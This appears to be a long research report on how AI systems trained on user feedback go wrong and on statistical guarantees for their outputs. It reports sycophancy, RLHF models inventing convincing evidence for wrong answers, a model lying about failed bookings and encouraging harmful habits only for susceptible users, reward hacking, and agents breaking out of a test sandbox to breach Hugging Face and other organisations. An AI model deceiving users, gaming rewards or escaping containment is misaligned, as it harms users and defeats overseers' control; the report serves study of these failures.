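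The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were partly what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Users would probably have liked the update whether its answers were better or only more flattering. Testing it on more people would have reduced the random error but not this bias. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than its popularity.

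OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and says this removed much of the harm. It then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let some users try updates early, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B test results look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

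Neither statement includes a figure for sycophancy before or after any of these remedies, so their effect is hard to judge. The explanation of the cause is also tentative. OpenAI does not describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, which would have been the most direct test. It could restore the old version without being sure of the cause, which is a good reason for operators to keep a version they can return to.

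### Why users reward flattery

Experiments with people support OpenAI's suspicion that users' ratings favour agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts asking for advice, in each of which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

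The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

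Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues reported that people rated its replies 9% higher in quality. RLHF can greatly amplify this modest difference. A user who clicks a rating right after such a conversation would also be giving their opinion just when the model had made them more confident of being right.

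Replacing a warm style with a neutral, machine-like one did not significantly reduce the replies' influence on these judgements, and neither did telling participants that the replies came from an AI system. A developer therefore has to change what the replies endorse, not just how friendly they sound. The experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone actually failed to apologise.

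### Wrong answers that raters accept

Paid raters have less reason to enjoy flattery, but training on their approval can still make errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers, answering questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and writing short programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

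The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from careful ratings of arguments and once with one built from general chatbot preferences. They had too few ratings to build a reward model for programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This rule matched the evaluators' judgements nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

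| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they compare how convincing its errors were. After RLHF, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of them passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the program it wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% and was easier to recognise as faulty.

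Training on approval can also weaken a statistical guarantee that depends on human reviewers. Reviewers of the model trained on general preferences caught about 53% of its wrong answers before RLHF and 30% afterwards. If a bank's reviewers have the same catch rates and find no errors in 3,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.19% before the training and 0.34% after it. A bank that kept using the old catch rate would understate the bound, so it needs to measure the rate again after every round of training.

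Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained with RLHF, Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing.

Rewarding correctness instead of approval raised the share of correct outputs, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. It requires a way to check answers during training, which exists for many programs but not for most advice. The percentages may not apply to current systems, because the models had only about 7 billion weights and people with more time might have caught more errors.

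### Treating susceptible users differently

Paid raters usually judge a model without telling it anything about themselves, but users often reveal a great deal in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether a model could learn to use this information. Other language models played the users and rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. The researchers then repeatedly trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

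In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Some users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit, and within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage them.

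The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves. It encouraged the harmful behaviour only with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about 20 would come from susceptible users, so an average satisfaction score would reveal almost nothing. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

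The remedies they tried were only partly successful:

- **More safety training.** Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering by another model.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful before they could be used for training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. In some other settings it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

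When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A reader could easily mistake this reasoning for a sincere error of judgement.

Williams and colleagues designed users who would reward harmful replies, so their results don't show how common such users are. The results do show that developers can't rely on the good judgement of most users to protect the rest. People can also deliberately rate harmful replies highly so that a model learns to produce them.

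### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

A reward can also cause problems outside the setting where developers apply it. From GPT-5.1 on, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless but easy to count, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it through several generations of models.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, while investigating complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with users. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to check for the word. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem especially alarming at the time, but they looked more closely after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

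1. They compared different groups of ChatGPT responses. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful and enthusiastic. It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.
2. They examined the rewards from training. Using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, they compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets.
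3. They followed the habit through training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although only the Nerdy condition received the reward. If goblins had doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy outputs, for example, they would also have nearly doubled from a much lower level elsewhere.
4. They searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most of the frogs were legitimate.

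The last step may explain why the models kept mentioning goblins after the reward ended. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as training examples. The reward had made goblins more common in those outputs, so the next model learned to mention them too. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words such as "goblin" from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to avoid such words. That could suppress the words in Codex, but it did not undo what the model had learned.

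This explanation is stronger than the one for GPT-4o because the investigators checked several links between the reward and the behaviour. They have good evidence that the reward favoured goblins and that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting. They did not report training a second GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples, so it is less certain how much those examples contributed. Sycophancy would also be harder to trace this way, because investigators can search millions of outputs for "goblin", but no word search would find every case of unjustified agreement.

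### Feedback loops without retraining

A model's outputs can also drift while its weights stay fixed. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones et al., 2024) describes an agent that writes social media posts to attract attention. The agent reads its earlier posts and people's reactions, then writes new versions that are likely to get a stronger response. Over several rounds, engagement rises, but so does toxicity, because controversial posts attract attention.

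An agent can change its methods as well as its text in response to feedback. If a payment fails because an account has too little money, an agent that keeps trying to complete the task might move money from another account without permission. In both cases, the feedback enters the text the model is continuing, so the model can respond to it without further training.

A test that scores one answer to one request will miss this behaviour. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing models over more rounds of feedback and with unexpected events such as errors. An operator can end such a loop by starting a new conversation, unless the system has a memory store where it saved what the agent learned.

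### When does learning from users last?

Most of these experiments cover a few rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models that learned every night from their own work. In the main tests, a model with 0.6 billion weights did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night a judge decided which attempts were good enough to train on. The model started at about 13 out of 100 on a separate set of tasks that measured its progress.

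| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| software that knew the true outcome | 63.2 |
| a fixed rule that read the user's explicit verdict without error | 41.6 |
| the model itself | 27.0 |
| the model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| nobody (no learning) | 14.2 |

When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week and then dropped. In a year-long test where it also read users' reactions, its score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes still scored 61. Alternative training methods, including some meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

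Kongsilp then trained a separate small model to judge from users' reactions whether an attempt had succeeded. This model took no part in the shopping and stayed fixed, so the shopping model could not alter it. An early version sometimes mistook politeness for success. In one case, the shopping model failed to buy a pair of loafers, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the small model scored the thanks as full approval. Three of five test runs collapsed after the first night because the shopping model had been trained on one to three failures scored as successes in this way.

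A later version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if it was not. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and abandoned requests as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer cases of plain acceptance (59%, down from 70%). After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 achieved by learning from true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one failure on the first night.

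The four successful runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although failures made up at most 10% of their training examples. They had only about two usable reactions a day, which may have caused the decline. But other runs with even fewer examples had kept their gains for two weeks, so the cause remains unclear.

Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end with lower scores when failures made up a larger share of what they learned from (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs began at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or below.

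Even a perfect reader of users' reactions would fail if the users couldn't see the result. In a second set of tests, models handled airline and shop customer-service requests from simulated customers who could not see the company's database. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and happily thanked the agent, although it had not completed the task. The reader interpreted these reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger of the two models, which had 1.7 billion weights, went from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4% in a month.

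Learning only from true successes did not fully solve the problem either. The larger model's score fell from 23% to 13%, possibly because about three-quarters of its successes came from airline tasks and it got worse at the others. This explanation is tentative because there were only three runs of each kind. The study's users were all simulated, and in the shop the models mainly learned to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products.

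Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. A bank following this advice would check its transfer records before training its chatbot on a customer's thanks for a cancelled transfer. It would also balance the examples across different kinds of request, so that the chatbot does not learn only from the ones it already handles well.

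## What can be proved about a running system's outputs?

The experiments on training from feedback show what happened to particular models but don't guarantee how other models will behave. A few mathematical results do give guarantees about outputs that a running system has not yet produced, but each is narrow in scope and depends on assumptions that an operator can break without noticing.

### Can a user steer a model by correcting it?

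A bank employee who finds a chatbot's letter too stiff might ask for something less formal and expect a suitable letter after a few tries. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed at Apple, treats this expectation as a claim to test. It describes a conversation as a control process in which the user's messages are the inputs and the model's replies are the states. A measuring program turns each reply into a category or a number, such as a formality score from 0 to 1.

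The reachable set of a starting prompt contains every measured result that some series of user messages can produce after a given number of turns. A model is controllable over a range of results if users can reach every result in that range from every starting prompt. Nobody can test every prompt, so the researchers look for results that users can reach from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting prompts.

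They estimate these sets by sampling. For one starting prompt, they divide the possible results into N bins, draw user inputs at random, and record the bins in which the replies land. Their first theorem gives the number of samples, m, that is enough to find every bin that the inputs hit with probability p or more:

m ≥ max( N, ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p) )

Here δ_R is the accepted chance of missing such a bin. The reasoning is similar to that behind the zero-failure bound for safety tests. The chance that m samples all miss one such bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.001, the formula gives 180 samples per starting prompt.

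The second theorem gives the number of starting prompts, k. The researchers keep only the bins that turned up for all k of them, and need

k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the final list may wrongly include, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, k is 57. If the individual reachable sets are correct, a bin that fewer than 90% of starting prompts can reach has at most a 0.25% chance of surviving all 57 (0.9⁵⁷).

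The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ = 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁷, or about 90%. The test takes 57 × 180 = 10,260 conversations. Allowing a 1% risk of error in each reachable set would reduce that number by a quarter, but the risks accumulate over 57 prompts, so the overall confidence would drop to 54%. Neither theorem depends on how the model works inside.

### Corrections that overshoot

Cheng and colleagues applied this test to three small models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, that wrote stories at a requested level of formality. The conversations ran for five turns. After each story, an automatic message told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and actual scores. Real users seldom give feedback that precise.

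When the first request contained no examples, none of the three models became fully controllable within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal writing. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range from at least 90% of starting prompts by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. One turn with five examples also made Qwen and Gemma more controllable than five turns of corrections without examples, while the reverse was true of SmolLM3.

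The models' corrections often overshot the requested formality, and with Qwen and Gemma this was more visible when they had examples. A user therefore has to check each new version as carefully as the first.

Larger models did better, but even a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average when it had no examples, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Gemma3-4B had almost perfect results on easier tasks, where it was asked for an odd or even number or for a string of a given length. Because results differ so much between tasks, it is unsafe to infer from success on one that a model will follow corrections on another, and none of these models is near the current frontier.

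The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of user inputs, the starting prompts and the measuring program chosen for the test. Cheng and colleagues say that it does not transfer if any of these change. It provides little information about uncommon results. A reply that appears 1% of the time falls below the 5% cut-off, and about one time in six it would not appear in 180 samples.

The larger difficulty for a bank is that controllability shows that users can get certain outputs, not that unsafe outputs are impossible. Even if some message gets the chatbot to state the one-hour limit on cancelling transfers from 90% of starting prompts, the chatbot may still tell other customers that they have 24 hours. A model that is fully controllable over formality can produce every level of it, including levels the bank would never want in a letter. To exclude an output, the bank would have to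 show that no input leads to it, and a random sample of inputs can't establish that.

### Answering only when past cases support it

An operator who cannot make a model answer correctly can still choose which answers to release. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for making this choice using past cases for which the operator knows the right answer.

Suppose the bank's model sorts customers' messages into ten kinds of request and gives each kind a probability.

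1. The bank takes 99 past messages whose correct label its staff have confirmed.
2. For each message it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off.
4. For a new message, it keeps every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

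The correct label will be among those kept with a probability of at least 90%. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain the guarantee by ranking the scores. If the new message comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places fall at or below the cut-off. In general, an operator with n past cases uses the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and gets

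P(the right answer is kept) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted error rate. Statisticians call this version split conformal prediction, because the operator sets aside cases that were not used to train the model. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce long lists of labels. The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. A new product, a new group of customers or a change in how people phrase their requests can break this assumption.

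The bank might let the system act when only one label remains and pass every other message to staff. This approach, called abstention, does not guarantee that 90% of the answers the system gives will be right. Suppose that of 100 messages, 80 leave several labels, always including the right one, and 20 leave a single label that is wrong half the time. The right label is on the list for 90 of the 100 messages, as promised, but half of the 20 answers the system acts on are wrong.

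### How many of the released answers are wrong?

Free text makes this harder because there is no short list of labels to check. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, instead give each answer an uncertainty score, such as perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote. The system answers only if the score is at or below a cut-off that the operator sets from n past questions. By the same ranking argument, the probability that it answers a new question is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

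They then derive a lower limit on the share of released answers that are correct:

P(correct, given an answer) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

where c is the number of past questions that the model answered correctly, and 1 − β is roughly the share of those correct answers that passed the cut-off. Suppose the bank has 999 past questions, of which the model got 700 right, and it sets the cut-off so that the system answers 70% of questions. If 600 of the 700 correct answers pass, the limit is 85.6%.

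This limit is less solid than the first result. The derivation treats the model's accuracy on the past questions, c/n, as its exact accuracy on future ones, but a sample only estimates that accuracy. The error is probably small with 999 questions but might not be with 50. The limit can also be too low to be useful. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers released by the researchers' best method were correct.

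*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the sampling error in a method for models that choose among fixed options. The method proposes a series of cut-offs using half of the past cases and tests them on the other half, from the strictest to the most permissive. A cut-off passes if a 90% upper confidence bound on the error rate among its answers is below the target, and testing stops at the first failure. With a 10% target and 100 answered cases, a cut-off passes only if it has five errors or fewer. If future cases resemble the test cases, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen cut-off keeps the error rate within the target. If no cut-off passes, the system abstains on every case.

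The score has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and some scores can't always do this. Semantic entropy, a popular score, measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers to the same question. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B often gave the same wrong answer in every sample. These wrong answers had an entropy near zero, as did many correct ones, so no cut-off could remove the wrong answers and keep those correct ones.

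The effect was clearest when the target was strict. With an 8-billion-parameter model and biomedical questions, the researchers chose cut-offs that met such targets on past cases, but the error rate on new questions stayed well above them. They chose the cut-offs without a confidence bound. A method with one would have avoided exceeding the targets by refusing to answer nearly every question. Adding a probe trained to predict correctness from the model's activations generally helped, though not reliably on the hardest medical questions. These results cover only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Phillips and colleagues expect that larger models may fail differently.

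### When old cases stop resembling new ones

Saeed and colleagues also tested their method on new cases that differed from the old ones. They moved models from tasks such as sorting news to ones such as identifying what bank customers want, changed how common each answer was, and removed the correct option from the list. With a 10% target, their own score with certified cut-offs exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. Certified cut-offs based only on the model's highest probability exceeded it in 5 to 15 tests. Ordinary conformal sets, with the model answering only when the set contained one option, exceeded it in 9 to 14. The researchers say that no guarantee is possible for a kind of change the operator has not seen.

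An operator can also break the guarantee even when users' requests stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied temperature and quantization (storing the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory), two settings that companies routinely adjust after deployment. Both change the probabilities the model assigns, and the conformal cut-off depends on those probabilities.

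In an invented example, a model gives three labels probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the second label is correct. The bank's cut-off keeps any label with at least 25%, so the correct label stays on the list. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to 66%, 24% and 11%. The correct label now drops out, although the message, the weights and the cut-off have not changed.

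The audit covered eight small models, four datasets and 12 combinations of settings. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the researchers deployed the models with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, and aimed to keep the right answer 90% of the time.

| Settings used to choose the cut-off | Right answer kept, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| the same as in deployment | 90.2% |
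| different, average of 11 alternatives | 63.9% |
| different, worst alternative for each model | 50.8% |

Researchers usually evaluate these methods with the same settings throughout, which would have produced only the first row. The damage varied widely. The average fell to 82.7% on a set of common-sense questions but stayed within a few points of the target on commands for mobile phones. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting which change of settings would do harm.

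They did find a remedy for settings that the operator can list in advance, which is to compute a cut-off for each combination of settings and use the most permissive one. This restored the target in nearly all cases. It also makes the lists of possible answers longer, so a bank that acts only when one answer remains would pass more messages to its staff. Retraining the model on users' feedback also changes its probabilities, and no list of settings covers that, so the bank would have to choose its cut-off again after every update.

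### Adjusting the cut-off after each error

Gibbs and Candès proposed a form of conformal prediction that needs no resemblance between old and new cases. It uses feedback to keep moving the cut-off. In round t, the system uses an error level αₜ in place of the fixed α. It then learns whether it made an error, which here means that the right answer was not among those it kept. If so, errₜ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The next level is

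αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the long-run target and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, every error lowers the level by 0.009 and every success raises it by 0.001. A lower level makes the system keep more candidate answers, so errors become less likely. One error cancels nine successes, and the level can stay within a fixed range only if errors make up close to a tenth of all rounds.

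The level does stay within a fixed range. If it falls below 0, the system keeps every possible answer and cannot make an error, so the level has to rise again. If it goes above 1, the system keeps nothing, every round is an error, and the level has to fall. Adding up all the steps over T rounds then gives

| average error − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)

With a starting level of 0.1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.91 / 100 = 0.0091.

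| Rounds | Largest gap from the target | Possible error rates with a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 points | any |
| 1,000 | 9.1 points | 0.9% to 19.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.91 points | 9.09% to 10.91% |
| 100,000 | 0.09 points | 9.91% to 10.09% |

The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an opponent has chosen to cause errors. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the cut-off swing more from one round to the next. The researchers tested the method on stock prices by predicting a range for each day's volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges based on a fixed level repeatedly missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while adjusting the level kept the error rate near the 10% target.

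The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because the system can always keep more answers. A model that guessed at random would meet the same bound, but its lists would be too long to be useful. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one, since it holds only on average over the stream of cases. It does not apply to the answer that a particular customer receives. If 9,000 English-speaking customers get an error rate of 5% and 1,000 Portuguese-speaking customers get one of 55%, the overall rate is 10%.

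The rule also requires knowing in every round whether the system was right. On the stock market, the day's prices show this. A bank often finds out only if a customer complains, and users' reactions are noisy and often mistaken. If customers reported a third of the errors and never complained about right answers, the rule would hold reported errors at 10% while the true rate settled near 30%. If later training made wrong answers more persuasive, customers would report fewer of them, and the rule would let more wrong answers through.

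### Learning from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down

Even honest users can rate only the answers they see, so their ratings don't show the operator whether an answer the system withheld was good. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method called ExAUL for this situation. It starts with a fixed list of cut-offs, 1,000 in their tests, and gives each one a weight. For each question it picks a cut-off at random according to the weights, and the system answers if its confidence is at least that high. The method then lowers the weights of cut-offs that led to wrong answers or abstentions, with wrong answers counting for much more.

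The system can use one rating to evaluate many cut-offs. If it answered with a confidence of 0.8, every cut-off up to 0.8 would have released the same answer and received the same rating. If it abstained, every cut-off above its confidence would also have led it to abstain. Because the system learns about many cut-offs at once, the method's theoretical limit on errors shrinks over time as quickly as that of a method that always sees the correct answer.

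The limit is still loose over realistic periods. With 1,000 cut-offs, 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the theorem allows the number of wrong answers to exceed the target by about 7.5% of all the questions. If the target were 5%, a system that never abstained could have an error rate of 12.5%. If it abstained half of the time, the permitted excess would be spread over half as many answers, and the rate could reach 19%. For a system that never abstains, bringing the limit within one percentage point of the target takes about 1.7 million questions.

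In a later revision of the paper, the researchers tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 in a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions, with other language models asking the questions and rating the answers. With a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among released answers fell to about 11%, compared with 19% when the system answered everything. In the main tests, a small model rated each answer after seeing the correct one, and its ratings agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time when the researchers checked them. Real users usually don't have the correct answer, and many never give a rating.

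The tests also show how an overall error rate can hide a higher rate on one type of question. Lee and colleagues mixed an easier set of trivia questions with a harder set that people had typed into a search engine. With a 10% target, the error rate was about 5% to 7% on the easier set and 16% to 21% on the harder one, whatever the mixture. When the harder questions made up 80% of a steady stream, GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 13.8%, which was above the target but within what the theorem allows after 60,000 questions.

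The theorem limits the rate of bad ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to a flattering wrong answer, the method counts it as correct. An operator could therefore meet the guarantee exactly with a system that misleads people, as long as users rate its answers well.

### Can training rule a behaviour out?

All of these methods accept some errors, but an operator wants some outputs never to occur. Developers mostly use training to prevent them, and RLHF makes an output rarer without bringing its probability to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt exists that will bring the unwanted behaviour back, even when its remaining probability is small.

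They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources:

P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good

P_bad is a source of text that shows the unwanted behaviour, P_good is the rest, and w is the weight of P_bad before the model reads a prompt. Training can make w tiny, but a prompt changes the weights because the model continues the text it receives, and some texts are far more typical of one source than the other.

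The theorem states that if w is above zero, there is a prompt after which the model behaves, on average, almost as badly as P_bad alone. The number of sentences that is enough is

(1/β) × ( ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 )

where ε is how close to the behaviour of P_bad the model has to come, and β measures how strongly each sentence distinguishes the two sources. The weight enters only through its logarithm. If β is 5, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds about 1.4 sentences to this length.

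The result depends on three assumptions:

- The unwanted behaviour must come from a distinct source within the mixture. Any model's output can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the two parts may not differ in the way the proof needs.
- That source must go on behaving badly whatever text comes first.
- Each further sentence must, on average, distinguish the two sources by at least β, however long the text already is.

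A low but non-zero probability is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply. The theorem also does not apply if training removes the bad source completely. The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed and that the prompt can be as long as necessary, so a tight limit on prompt length could in principle protect a well-trained model.

Nobody knows how to separate a real model into such sources. To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to show an unwanted trait and used it in place of P_bad. The original model, which had been through RLHF, lost its good behaviour after a few sentences, at roughly the length the theory predicted. This supports the theory for one older family of models and two traits, but a trained copy may be easier to distinguish from the original model than any source within that model.

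The same experiments suggested that RLHF may have a drawback, because the estimate of β was about five times higher for the model with RLHF than for the same model without it. If training cut w from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 4 to 20, the sufficient length for ε = 0.1 would fall from 2.6 sentences to 1.2. The behaviour would then be a million times rarer in ordinary use but possibly easier to provoke on purpose. The researchers leave this as a conjecture.

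In this theory, two common safeguards only lengthen the prompt needed to make the model misbehave. A fixed instruction to behave well adds length in proportion to its own. Generating n answers and releasing the best adds ln(n)/β sentences, or less than one sentence for 100 answers and β = 5. The proof does not cover controls outside the model, such as a filter on its answers or a limit on its permissions.

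## How quickly do explanation and feedback act when a system fails?

Filters and cut-offs let some bad outputs through, and the damage then depends on how fast people respond. If a fault does harm at a steady rate r, the total is roughly

harm ≈ r × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank chatbot's false 24-hour limit on cancelling transfers costs customers £5,000 a day. The bank takes ten days to notice the error, three to find the outdated document behind it and one to replace the document, so customers lose £70,000. An instant, correct explanation would save three days and £15,000. A monitor that detected the error after one day would save £45,000. The bank could also switch off all answers about cancellations as soon as it noticed the error, without waiting to find the cause, which would limit the loss to about £50,000.

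Some failures do all their damage before anyone responds. An agent that deletes 100 customer records a minute, from a database of 1,000 with no backup, finishes in ten minutes. Responding in 15 minutes instead of an hour would save nothing, but responding in five would save half the records. If the harm is a single irreversible act, such as publishing a password, only a check beforehand can help.

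### Five failures and their dates

| Failure | Onset | Detection | Explanation | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | by 13 July, by the victim; 20 July, OpenAI links it to its own agents | 26 August | 13 July, victim cuts off access; 19–20 July, OpenAI stops the tests |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August, by an OpenAI audit | 10 September, in an email to the agency | repairs under way by 14 September |
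| Anthropic models breach three organisations | from April 2026 | by 30 July, probably by an audit | 30 July | unclear |
| GPT-4o update flatters users | 24–25 April 2025 | within days, from early use and users' feedback | May 2025 | from 28 April, OpenAI restores the old version |
| OpenAI models overuse "goblin" | November 2025 | November 2025, after users' complaints | 2026, after GPT-5.4 | from March 2026, but the habit persists in GPT-5.5 |

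People stopped the Hugging Face intrusion and the flattery before they could fully explain either. OpenAI had to explain the goblins before it could stop them, because it needed to know which reward to remove, and by then the next model was already in training.

The three intrusions happened while developers were training or testing models that lacked some of the safeguards in customers' versions. The intrusions reached real organisations, but the delays may be different for deployed models.

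### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages.

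OpenAI had seen signs of this weeks earlier. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using the server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Staff investigated and correctly concluded that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages through the server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began 14 days later.

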